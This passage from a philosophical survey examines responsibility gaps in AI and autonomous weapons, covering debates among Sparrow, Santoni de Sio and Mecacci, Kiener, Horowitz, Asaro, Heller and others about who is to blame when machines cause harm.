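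Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman holds Green fully to blame for what he chose to do, but also blames the superiors who left him on duty. This is a problem for Sparrow, who thinks that an agent's own choice tends to keep others from being responsible for what that agent does.

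Commanders can apply the same principle to weapons by limiting where and how they use them. In the late 1970s, the US Navy introduced Captor, an undersea mine that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Captor could not distinguish war from peace, so naval commanders had to decide when and where to lay it. Schieman compares more sophisticated weapons to teenagers, whom the law gives some freedoms but not others because they are less mature than they may appear. He thinks commanders should be similarly conservative about what they let a machine do.

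But a commander "should have known" about a danger only if there was some warning of it. Green's superiors had plenty of warning, but a commander whose robot has passed every realistic test may have none. Sparrow would say that it is unfair to blame her, and Schieman's response to this complaint is "so much the worse for fairness". That concedes too much, because the question is whether anyone can *fairly* be blamed.

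Schieman could give a better answer. If the commander knows that nobody can predict how the robot will choose its targets, that is enough warning, and she is to blame if she sends it somewhere it might meet surrendering soldiers. She has an excuse only if she had good evidence that it would leave them alone.

### Does the weapon decide anything?

Robillard (2017) argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that it is incoherent to say a weapon really makes decisions but is not responsible for them. He thinks the weapon is either a human institution in physical form, which we should treat like any other problem of collective action, or a genuine agent, with responsibilities and with rights or interests of its own. He sums up his view as "no killer robots, just us" in a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017).

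"Incoherent" seems too strong, since a ten-year-old makes genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them. But this doesn't show that any weapon is like a ten-year-old. Sparrow relies here on writers who predict that machines will equal or surpass human intelligence, and says that he is agnostic about how much autonomy weapons will have.

He also uses "autonomous" in more than one sense. When he excuses the programmer, he emphasises that she could not predict or control what the machine would do. When he excuses the commander, he says that unpredictability is not enough and that the machine must really choose. Yet the choice must not be so real that the machine itself is responsible. It matters which of these he means:

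| What "autonomous" means | Is the commander to blame for an atrocity? | Is the machine to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to predict. | She may be, as with artillery. | No |
| It chooses as a responsible adult does. | She is if she should have seen it coming. | Yes |
| It chooses as a child does. | This is what Kony's case puts in dispute. | No |

Sparrow's argument depends on weapons having the childlike kind of autonomy, and on that autonomy relieving the commander of responsibility. At one point he comes close to making the second claim true by definition, when he says that if we hold anyone else responsible for what an agent does, we must deny that the agent acted autonomously. On that definition, showing that the commander is to blame shows only that the weapon wasn't autonomous. This makes the argument very hard to refute, but it may then not apply to any weapon that an army builds.

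### From responsibility to respect

By 2016, Sparrow was using a more modest definition of autonomous weapons. It is close to the US Department of Defense's, but adds that the weapon must be complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly. He grants that such weapons might one day distinguish military from civilian targets better than people do in some settings, such as combat between aircraft, so he looks for an objection that would apply even to an accurate weapon.

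Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever we intentionally do to people, even in war, we must do to them as persons. An officer who decides to shoot an enemy can still relate to him as a person. When a robot selects the target, it seems that nobody has decided whether this particular person should live or die, a worry that Peter Asaro had also raised. Sparrow's 2007 paper appealed to respect only to support the rule that someone must be responsible, but respect is now his main argument.

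Sparrow sees that this works only if we think of the robot as the killer. If it is a tool, the killer is the officer who launches it. She doesn't know whom it will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow now suspects that his earlier argument depends on a "richer and more demanding" idea of autonomy. He says some of the weapons that military laboratories are designing will probably have no agency. For those weapons, he no longer has an argument that the commander escapes responsibility.

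Sparrow falls back on the idea that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the disrespect it expresses, and what counts as mutilation varies between societies. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots with a licence to kill. He takes this to show that most people think it disrespectful to send a robot to kill someone, and he thinks this is enough to justify a treaty banning such weapons. But people might also be hostile because they expect the robots to malfunction, which would be a worry about safety rather than respect.

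In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) deny that autonomous weapons really differ in this regard from weapons that armies already accept. They add that sending robots is consistent with respect if it would be permissible to send soldiers and the robots would kill fewer civilians. Simpson and Müller expect the hostility to fade as people get used to robots, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. Sparrow suspects that public outrage will grow instead. But he accepts that if the campaign for a ban fails, these weapons may become as familiar as artillery and submarines, and that his argument would then "eventually lapse".

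## Is there really a responsibility gap?

Sparrow's argument requires a weapon that makes its own choices, and probably no army has one. Matthias makes the broader claim that even if no machine chooses anything, cars, diagnostic programs and office software might do harm for which nobody is to blame.

### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the responsibility gap is four problems with different causes.

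| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who is blameworthy for a wrong, given what she intended, knew and controlled | An automated car causes an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to each other | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that software produced. |
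| Public accountability | An explanation from public officials to a forum that can question and judge them | A welfare office relies on a private contractor's software, and the contractor will not disclose why it failed. |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | A manager sincerely believes that her product makes life more comfortable and that its effect on privacy is not her concern. |

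Only the culpability gap concerns blame, and it is the one Matthias and Sparrow describe. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think learning machines make this gap worse but did not create it, because companies and bureaucracies could already do harm that no individual could have predicted or prevented.

Finding someone to blame would close the culpability gap but might leave the others open. Suppose a welfare office wrongly refuses thousands of claims because its director bought software without testing it. The director is to blame, but a claimant who asks why the office refused her claim may still get no answer, because the director doesn't understand the software and the contractor won't explain it. A doctor who is to blame for using a diagnostic program against advice may also be unable to explain its diagnosis.

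The manager's case is different. She doesn't see that she has a duty to protect her customers' privacy, but she should, so her ignorance is no excuse if they come to harm. We can blame her because of this gap in active responsibility. It would still be better to close the gap, because by the time we blame her the harm has happened.

*Responsibility Gaps*, an overview article, points out that software which explains its decisions might help an agency answer to the public and still leave nobody to blame. It concludes that putting all four problems under one name invites confusion. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would reply that the problems affect one another. Engineers who expect to escape blame, for example, have less reason to be careful. That is a good reason to study the problems together, but evidence for one is not evidence for another, so a doctor's inability to explain a diagnosis doesn't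 show that nobody is to blame for it.

### Does the blame go to whoever took the risk?

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), deny that machines create any gap in blame. Peter Königs calls gaps a "philosophical mirage". According to *Responsibility Gaps*, he holds that AI systems never act independently of the people who build and use them, so the harm they do comes from somebody's recklessness or malice. Sebastian Köhler compares using an autonomous machine to using a trained dog and regards the hard cases as accidents, according to *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke 2023).

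The best argument for this position is that people are responsible for the risks they choose to take. The owner of a self-driving car can't know when or where it will crash, but as *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out, she knows what kinds of accident to expect, such as hitting a cyclist. If she uses the car anyway, perhaps to work on the way to the office, she has accepted that risk, and if she didn't know about it, she should have. The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

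Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object to a similar proposal because, they argue, knowing that something might go wrong doesn't make a person responsible when it does. Someone who goes on holiday knows that a criminal might mug her, but she isn't responsible for the mugging. A careful driver who hits a swerving cyclist is a better example, because the holidaymaker risks only her own safety and there is a mugger to blame. The driver took a reasonable risk and isn't to blame, just as hospitals aren't to blame for buying a screening program that misses fewer cancers than doctors would. In such cases, those who deny the gap have to say, as Köhler does, that the harm was an accident.

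Johannes Himmelreich has proposed a way to tell a gap from an accident, which *Responsibility Gaps* sets out. There is a gap if and only if:

1. something with only minimal agency does *x*;
2. no one is responsible for *x*; and
3. if a human person had done *x*, that person would be responsible for it.

A landslide fails the first condition. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist who swerved out of thick fog, the third condition fails, because no human driver could have stopped either. But suppose the car hits a cyclist in plain view on a clear day, and its makers and owner took all reasonable care. We would blame a human driver for this, so on Himmelreich's test there is a gap.

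The test may identify too many gaps, though. Suppose a dog that has always been gentle bites a child, even though its owner took every precaution. We would blame a man who bit a child, so if a dog has minimal agency, the test counts this as a responsibility gap too. Most people would call it an accident. A defender of the gap could say that they are wrong, or that we have become used to dogs. Either way, the disagreement is now about whether the bite calls for blame at all, not about what the owner did or knew.

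Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, think that the debate about machines repeats an old one about the "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and gratitude with which people respond to each other's conduct. In the case of the dog, for example, a philosopher who thinks the parents' resentment is evidence about responsibility will look for a person who deserves it, while one who thinks it is merely a natural reaction to a child's injury will see no gap if there is no such person.

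Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke try to assign responsibility before any harm occurs. They argue that nobody has a right to act freely in society unless she can recognise the same right in others and face blame for violating it. A machine can do neither, so it can act only under its user's right, and the user is responsible for what it does. They add that this encourages people to use machines responsibly and indirectly encourages companies to make safer ones. These are good reasons for having such a rule, but they don't show that the user has done anything wrong. If she followed every instruction and her self-driving car still ran someone down, her agreement to the rule would not make it any fairer to blame her.

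### Is the real problem a loss of control?

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think philosophers should worry about a "control gap" rather than a responsibility gap. As Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke describe this view, society has to tolerate some risk because it can never reduce risk to zero. If a machine's risk is below the tolerable level, the harm it does is accidental and nobody is responsible for it. If the risk is above that level, there is a control gap, and the remedy is a safer machine.

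Limiting errors has a practical advantage over assigning blame for them. A hospital can measure how often its software misses a tumour and set a limit, but knowing whom to blame for past misses doesn't prevent more of them.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues gets no "moral discount" for the wrongs she commits. That is true of the employee, because she could have done better each time and we can blame her if she didn't. But a machine can't be blamed in the first place, so its good record doesn't excuse anyone. The comparison works better for the people behind the machine. A company whose cars are safer than human drivers is still to blame if it ignored a known brake fault, even if the cars' overall risk stays below the tolerable level despite the fault.

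Setting that level is a harder problem, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise against Simpson and Müller, who also rely on a standard of tolerable failure. Engineers' standards of care for bridges are settled, but lawyers still disagree about what counts as reasonable care when manufacturers, programmers and users all influence how a system behaves. Anyone who calls a death an accident because everyone took reasonable care is assuming an answer to that dispute.

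Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are probably right that making machines safer should come first. This reduces the number of harms, but it doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame for those that remain.

### Two people and a missing warning

A responsibility gap can arise even when a machine doesn't learn and is easy to predict. Suppose a valve in a factory will burst unless its developer adds a warning to the control screen and the operator reads it. The developer adds no warning, the operator doesn't look at the screen, and the valve bursts.

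Neither the developer nor the operator could have prevented this alone. If the developer had added the warning, the operator would have missed it, and if the operator had looked, there would have been no warning to read. Each can truthfully say, "It would have happened whatever I did," even though they could easily have prevented it together.

This is a small case of the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the term in 1980, and most later writers have applied it to organisations with far more than two people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list those who may be involved in an automated car: the driver, the manufacturer, separate suppliers of digital systems and machine learning, other drivers whose journeys provide the data, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. A crash might require a small contribution from each of them.

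When many people contribute to a harm, whether there is a responsibility gap depends partly on how much blame there ought to be. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we can assign to people and the amount a case seems to require. On this definition, there can be a gap even when several people are partly to blame. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a similar point about the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The inquiry found the ferry company extremely sloppy, but the courts found nobody whose fault was serious enough to justify a penalty that would seem appropriate for almost 200 deaths.

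This assumes that there is a fixed amount of blame to share out. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* follows Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, with each person's slice getting smaller as more people join in. Two people can each be fully responsible for the same death. If that is right, adding people to a disaster neither dilutes nor increases anyone's blame. A crewman who falls asleep commits a minor fault, however many people drown as a result. Pettit's mismatch may therefore be genuine, but it comes from expecting blame to be as great as the harm, and it arises whenever a small mistake kills many people.

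### Who is responsible for the gap itself?

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, the computer scientists Jiang and Naumov (2025) try to make this kind of case precise. They count a person as responsible for a harm if it happened and she could have done something that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did afterwards. They assume that people act in turn, each knowing what the others have already done.

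Their example has the same structure as the valve. Two factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river, so the fish survive only if both factories hold back. For the valve, let *d* mean that the developer adds the warning and *o* that the operator reads the screen. The valve is safe only if *d* ∧ *o* (both happen). A prime marks an action that someone could have taken, as opposed to what she did. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

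- The operator is responsible if ¬(*d* ∧ *o*) ∧ ∃*o*′(*d* ∧ *o*′). This reduces to *d* ∧ ¬*o*: there was a warning and she didn't read it.
- The developer is responsible if ¬(*d* ∧ *o*) ∧ ∃*d*′∀*o*′(*d*′ ∧ *o*′). This is never true, because the operator might ignore any warning he adds.
- The gap contains every case in which the valve bursts and neither condition holds. It reduces to ¬*d*: there was no warning.

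So whenever the developer leaves out the warning, nobody is responsible for the burst valve. But he could have prevented this gap by adding the warning, because the operator would then have been responsible for any burst that followed. Jiang and Naumov therefore call the developer second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible.

| Developer | Operator | Result | Responsible for the burst | Responsible for the gap |
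|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the warning | Reads the screen | Safe | – | – |
| Adds the warning | Doesn't read it | Burst | Operator | – |
| Adds no warning | Reads the screen | Burst | Nobody | Developer |
| Adds no warning | Doesn't read it | Burst | Nobody | Developer |

They give an everyday example from academic conferences. If a reviewer fails to review a paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, the committee chair is responsible for that. If the chair was ill and had no replacement, there is a second-order responsibility gap as well.

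With more people there can be more orders of responsibility, but not indefinitely many. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* people each act once, in sequence, then after any harm at least one of them is responsible at some order no higher than *n*. They also show that deciding whether a given order *d* is enough is Π<sub>2*d*+1</sub>-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for problems in this class, and the class gets harder as *d* increases.

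The practical lesson is to have people make decisions in a set order. Give-way signs do this at a junction, so after a collision it is clear which driver should have waited. Similarly, a company could require that, before operators start work, its developers record which warnings they have added.

This definition of responsibility is too narrow as an account of blame, however. Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither could have saved him by not shooting, but both are murderers. Likewise, if the developer had a duty to add the warning and the operator had a duty to read it, both are to blame for neglecting their duties, even though neither acting alone could have saved the valve.

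The theorem also doesn't answer Matthias's argument. It assumes that everyone knows which combinations of actions cause harm, but Matthias's programmer doesn't know what her machine will do. And if one of the *n* agents is a machine, the formula may identify the machine as responsible, which still leaves nobody to blame.

### Can a group be responsible when its members are not?

Another way to deal with the problem of many hands is to hold the group responsible. In Pettit's best-known argument for this, a three-person committee in an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund a safety measure. It will do so only if a majority agrees on each of three points, for instance that the danger is serious, that the measure would work, and that the employees can bear the cut.

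| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable cut? | Favours the pay cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The pay cut passes |

The pay cut passes even though all three members oppose it. An employee who thinks it unfair can't easily blame any of them, since each voted honestly and would have rejected the cut. Pettit concludes that the firm itself must be responsible, and that holding firms responsible is the only way to guard against such gaps in responsibility.

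Changing the voting rule would have drawbacks. Jiang and Naumov report a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that any procedure of this kind that leaves neither a gap nor "fragmentation" is a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome. Fragmentation roughly means that responsibility is split among several people.

Christian List extends Pettit's approach to AI. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, he thinks we can treat AI systems like corporations if they meet the conditions for responsibility. If they don't, he would require someone else to accept strict liability for the harm they do, as a second-best solution. Sven Nyholm looks instead at people and machines working together, and Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke place him among the writers who spread responsibility across that collaboration.

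Critics object that if a group is held responsible, a member may have to answer for its wrongs even though she wasn't reckless, malicious or negligent, and that nobody may be held to account if everyone is responsible. Pettit can answer the first point that a firm's guilt doesn't make its members guilty, but they may still have to pay for it. In his example, the employees who lost wages own the firm, so they would be paying any compensation themselves.

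Still, a firm can do much of what we want from a responsible party. Its managers can hear a complaint, apologise on its behalf, pay damages and change the voting rule. A driver and her car can't do anything like this as a pair. If they form a team, the driver is the only member who can respond to blame, so calling the team responsible gives us nobody new to blame.

### Responsibility without fault

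Maximilian Kiener argues that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. He means answerability, not blame. On his view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not careless. He calls this "strict moral answerability".

Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver had an obligation to guard against such accidents, and he met it. But we would think him callous if he told the parents that their child's death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if they already know the facts.

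Kiener bases this on an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach but can't, that reason still counts in favour of the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or apologising. The driver had a reason to protect the child, and since he can no longer do that, the next best thing is to answer to the parents.

Kiener then imagines an automated car. Carol designed its software to speed up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. It would not have crashed with different software or different tyres. Carol and Dan both contributed, so both are answerable, and the testers, regulators and safety consultants may be too. A smaller contribution may make the duty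 to answer less urgent but doesn't remove it.

This creates another problem, because we can't question everyone, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary to single out a few. The problem may be easier than he suggests, since he also says that it may be right to approach the people with the greatest responsibility first, which would be a reasonable way to choose.

The obvious objection is that people can be answerable without being to blame, so the gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that a fair system for making people answer would leave no need for blame unless it uncovered some fault, and he challenges others to say what blame would add. One answer, from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, is that the prospect of blame makes people more careful, but this doesn't help in a true gap, where everyone was already careful. Their other answer is that victims need a legitimate target for their feelings,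 though whether people want someone to punish is partly an empirical question. Kiener's view therefore makes the gap in blame less troubling but doesn't close it.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that nobody may be to blame. He argues that computing professionals must still take responsibility for their systems because they are "morally entangled" with them, meaning that it is unclear where their own agency ends and the system's behaviour begins. He compares them to parents whose child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner. The parents didn't do it, but they should apologise and help to clean up. Parents who only criticised the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would not have understood what it is to be a parent.

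For developers, taking responsibility might mean apologising, helping victims understand what happened, and changing the system so it doesn't happen again. Goetze prefers this to legal liability or a professional code because it relies on duties people already recognise. A code can require developers to answer for their systems, but it doesn't explain why they should be the ones to do it.

He thinks entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, and that stronger entanglement creates a stronger duty. This seems to imply, awkwardly, that a programmer who loves her work owes the victims more than a colleague who is only there for the salary, even if they wrote the same code. It would be better to base the duty on what each contributed and what each can do to help.

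Kiener once defended the stronger view that a suitable person could make herself responsible for harm caused by a machine just by declaring that she was. Critics objected that she can't create responsibility out of nothing. He now suggests that if she is already one of many answerable people, her declaration could give others permission to hold her answerable. This is much more plausible, since people often volunteer to answer for a group. Like Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, the declaration identifies someone to answer for the harm without establishing who is to blame.

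### Are some gaps welcome?

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but do not worry about them, and Friedman puts them in a separate category in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*. John Danaher (2022) goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some gaps are welcome. He is thinking of choices in which even the right decision does serious harm.

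Suppose two patients need a ventilator and a hospital has only one. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher sees three ways to deal with such choices. We can pretend they aren't tragic, make someone bear the burden of choosing, or delegate the choice. He thinks each is sometimes appropriate, but that delegating to a machine has particular advantages. It spares people anguish that a machine can't feel, and it may help get the right thing done when a person would hesitate.

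However, somebody has to tell the machine how to choose. If the hospital's managers decide that the ventilator goes to whichever patient is more likely to survive, they have made the tragic choice themselves, only earlier and about people they haven't met. That may well be less painful, but they are still answerable for it.

It is also unclear how much blame people avoid by delegating a decision to a machine. A doctor who gives the ventilator to the right patient isn't to blame for the other patient's death, whether she or a machine makes the choice. Delegating the choice instead spares her the feeling that she is to blame. This may be a kindness to someone who makes such decisions every week. But the feeling also gives her a reason to keep asking whether the hospital's rule is right, and she may ask less often when she no longer has to apply it herself.

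*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a more modest argument for not worrying about the gap. We blame people partly to prevent further wrongs and partly to show that the victim mattered, and we can often do both without blame. If a recruitment program ignores all applications from women, a programmer may be able to fix it whether or not anyone is to blame. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier, a funeral shows that he mattered.

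The first point is sound, at least when the programmer can find the fault. The second is weaker, because funerals also honour people who die peacefully at 90. A funeral shows that the dead man mattered, but not that anything went wrong in how he died. An explanation and an apology from the people Kiener calls answerable would come closer to giving his family what they are missing.

### Who gets the credit?

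If nobody is to blame when a machine fails, perhaps nobody deserves praise when it succeeds. Suppose a screening program finds a tumour that no doctor could have seen, and the patient lives. The doctor did only what she would have done for anyone else, and the developers had never heard of the patient. By Matthias's reasoning, they had too little control over this result to take credit for it.

Goetze thinks that developers are responsible either for both the harm and the good their systems do or for neither. He worries that they will use the confusion about responsibility to accept praise and deflect blame. He thinks they are entitled to something like the credit parents get for an exemplary child, as long as they also take responsibility when things go wrong.

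Success and failure are not quite symmetrical, however, because the developers were trying to find tumours, not miss them. The case for crediting them with the successes is therefore stronger than the case for blaming them for the failures. But they can't claim the successes merely because they built the program and knew roughly how often it would be right, since they knew just as well how often it would be wrong. If that knowledge connects them to the patient who lived, it also connects them to the one whose tumour the program missed, even though they may not be to blame for the miss.

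## What do Horowitz and Asaro say about human distance from decisions to kill?

Even if someone is always to blame for what a weapon does, that person may not feel responsible. Horowitz fears that autonomous weapons will let leaders and soldiers use force without feeling responsible, because they won't understand how the machine makes its decisions and won't have to answer for what it does. The philosopher Peter Asaro objects for a different reason. He thinks it is wrong to give a machine the authority to kill, regardless of how anyone feels about it or who takes the blame afterwards.

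### Three levels of weapon

Horowitz argues that the danger depends on how far a machine takes over the work of fighting. He divides autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems.

Many munitions already guide themselves. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, usually can't see her target. She decides to fire using long-range radar data, and the missile guides itself to the target. Israel's Harpy, which also finds its own target, circles until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it, whether the radar is on a military base or a school roof. Horowitz still sees little new here, because a person launches the Harpy and has to make sure there is a lawful target for it to find.

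A platform is something like a ship or an aircraft that selects targets and fires munitions at them. The guns that defend warships against missiles are close to this. A sailor normally picks the targets, but she can switch the gun to automatic if too many missiles arrive at once, and she can also stop it. Horowitz worries more about a drone that could fly thousands of miles searching for people to kill. No military seemed to be planning one in 2016. Whoever launched it might not understand how it would carry out its mission, and might come to see the drone as responsible for the deaths.

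An operational system, as Horowitz describes it, would do the work of generals and their staff, not just give human planners one more piece of information. It might estimate the chance of winning, decide whether to attack, plan the operation, and direct soldiers or robots to carry it out. Horowitz sees a "real and significant risk of moral offloading" with such a system. Its plan might make sense given its programming and still surprise everyone who had to follow it. In 2016, he knew of no such system, even in research, and thought people were unlikely to give up so much control over a war.

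### Would training and rules help?

Horowitz proposes remedies for both causes of his fear. Training would teach operators how a weapon works and encourage them to feel personally accountable for using it. Rules would settle who is accountable for its use. For example, an army could hold a commander accountable for a robot soldier's war crimes, as it generally does for the crimes of her human soldiers. Horowitz would also restrict the situations in which armies may use autonomous platforms.

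He admits that holding the commander accountable is arguably unfair if the robot malfunctions through no fault of hers. But the rule would give her a strong reason to use the robot only where she was confident in it.

The rule would probably make her more careful, but it might not make her feel responsible. A commander who expects to take the blame for malfunctions she can't prevent may see herself as a scapegoat and still regard the deaths as the machine's doing. Training seems more promising, at least for platforms, because she can learn where a drone tends to fail and avoid using it there. It is harder to see how training would help with an operational system, since part of the appeal is that it might find plans its users would never have thought of. If they could follow its reasoning well enough to check it, they could do the planning themselves and use the software as an adviser.

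Horowitz also points out that accountability often fails without autonomous weapons. In 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft, and nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction. He asks whether we should hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than existing ones. That is a fair question, but the case also counts against his remedy of making commanders accountable for autonomous weapons. If an army holds nobody accountable when its own crew is operating the weapon, it may not enforce that rule either.

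### What drone pilots feel

Critics have long worried that remote control makes killing too easy. Horowitz replies, citing a 2013 New York Times report, that drone pilots, who may be thousands of miles from the people they kill, suffer from post-traumatic stress disorder at similar rates to pilots in the cockpit.

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller shows in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the evidence is more mixed than this suggests. He cites 2019 research for the claim that drone operators have far lower rates of the disorder than soldiers in close combat. A 2021 study found that pilots of crewed aircraft had even fewer psychiatric symptoms than drone operators, while a 2013 study found no relevant difference between the two.

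None of this shows whether drone pilots feel responsible. A pilot may be distressed because she works long shifts or because she watched someone die, and a soldier may accept full responsibility for a killing and sleep well. Drone pilots' distress may show that physical distance doesn't protect people from the effects of killing, but it can't show what happens to people who hand the decision to a machine, because these pilots aim and fire the weapons themselves.

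### Why Asaro thinks nobody can delegate the decision

In 2009, Asaro, Sparrow and two colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to press for limits on armed robots. Much of the discussion that followed was about whether a robot could ever tell civilians from soldiers. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, treats this as an empirical question and asks instead whether a machine ought to make such decisions at all. His argument goes roughly as follows:

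1. Killing someone in war is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, which means that somebody must have considered whether it was justified.
2. The law of war can't do this considering for us, because people have to interpret its rules in each situation.
3. A machine can apply a rule, but it can't judge whether the rule suits the case, and it can't be responsible for the result.
4. An officer can pass on her authority to use force only to another responsible person, whom she then has a duty to oversee.
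5. So nobody can delegate to a machine the authority to start using lethal force.

The rule about civilians who join in the fighting shows what he means by interpretation. According to guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian loses protection from attack if his act is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is designed to help one side at the expense of the other. Suppose a villager shoots at soldiers who are unlawfully attacking his family. His act meets the first two conditions but not the third, because he is defending his family and not fighting for the enemy, so he keeps his protection. To apply this rule, a machine would have to recognise that a man was firing a rifle and also work out why.

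Asaro says there is "no measure of performance" that would justify replacing a human. Even if software could identify civilians better than any soldier, he thinks an army should use it to advise soldiers and leave the decision to them.

Asaro also calls the question of who can be held responsible "a separate concern". Suppose an army appoints someone to take the blame for its robots, as Champagne and Tonkens propose, and she always deserves it because she is careless about where she sends them. There would be no responsibility gap, but Asaro would still object because nobody would have considered any of the killings before they happened. His argument does need the claim that machines can't be responsible, since that is why they can't receive an officer's authority, but machines can't be responsible even when there is a person to blame.

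The weakest part of Asaro's argument is the word "arbitrary". In one ordinary sense of the word, a sniper who kills on a whim is more arbitrary than a machine that applies to everyone a rule lawyers debated for months. Asaro can answer that the lawyers never considered the particular person being killed. But an officer who orders an artillery barrage hasn't considered each person under it either, and few people think that makes all artillery illegitimate.

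Asaro requires a human decision in every use of force, so whether a weapon meets this requirement depends on what counts as one use. If an artillery barrage is a single use, perhaps launching a Harpy is too, and a person has made the decision. If every target needs its own decision, the Harpy doesn't meet the requirement, but some of the artillery may not either.

### Where Horowitz and Asaro part ways

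Both men worry about people becoming too distant from killing, but they would worry about different weapons.

| Case | Horowitz | Asaro |
|---|---|---|
| A missile searches for a certain type of radar and destroys it. | There is little new here, because a person decides to launch it. | He would probably object, because the missile selects the target. |
| A drone hunts for insurgents on its own. | Training, rules and limits on its use may be enough. | Nobody may delegate this decision. |
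| Software plans a battle, and soldiers choose whom to shoot. | The software has taken over the commander's part, where the risk of offloading is greatest. | This may be acceptable if the soldiers have the time and information to decide properly. |

Horowitz raises the last case and asks whether it would be less troubling than the hunting drone. He finds the comparison strange and doesn't answer the question. It is strange because a person can be close to each killing and still be far from the decision to fight. If software planned a battle, every soldier might think carefully before firing without anyone feeling responsible for the battle itself. An army could therefore meet Asaro's requirement and still have the problem that worries Horowitz most.

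### Has anyone delegated anything?

Heller thinks Asaro and other critics are wrong to say that autonomous weapons decide whom to kill. A weapon carries out a targeting rule, such as firing when a camera image matches one in a database with a probability above 95%. Whoever chose the rule has decided to kill the people who fit it. Armies have long made such broad decisions. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range, and soldiers use barrage fire to cover an area without aiming at anyone in particular.

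Heller replies similarly to arguments about dignity. Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons lack the "uniquely human capacity" to understand the value of a life, and that they reduce people to data points. He answers that people killed by a bomb from 25,000 feet are just as faceless to the crew that drops it. He thinks critics compare robots with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly, when real soldiers are often exhausted, frightened and biased.

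If Heller is right, a commander who says "the weapon decided" is mistaken, because she decided. But this doesn't address Horowitz's fear that commanders will make this mistake. Campaigners who warn that robots will make life-and-death decisions may encourage it.

Heller's account of the targeting rule is also too simple for weapons that learn. A person may choose the 95% threshold, but the software learns from examples what counts as a match, and the person may not know what it learned. The figure can also be misleading. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, 100 of them fighters, and the software correctly flags 95% of the fighters but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 95 fighters and 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 civilians, so only about 16% of the people it flags are fighters. An officer who approved this software because it was "95% accurate" did make a decision, but she didn't know that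 most of the people it flagged would be civilians. She is probably to blame for not asking, since anyone who chooses a rule for killing people should find out whom it will kill.

Heller also thinks that gaps in accountability are much rarer than critics claim. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. If the officer who launched it didn't know it might do this but the programmer did, a court could convict the programmer. If the programmer didn't know either, nobody is guilty of a war crime, but the same is true when a soldier shoots a child because he honestly mistakes a stuffed toy for a grenade. And once a weapon has made a particular mistake, anyone who keeps using it can hardly claim to be surprised when it makes that mistake again.

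This is a good reply to those who want to ban autonomous weapons because courts can't convict anyone. It is less helpful on moral responsibility. As Heller says, the soldier is innocent of a war crime even if his mistake was grossly negligent, but we would still blame him for it. So even if courts convicted equally few people in both kinds of case, there might be more people to blame in one than in the other.

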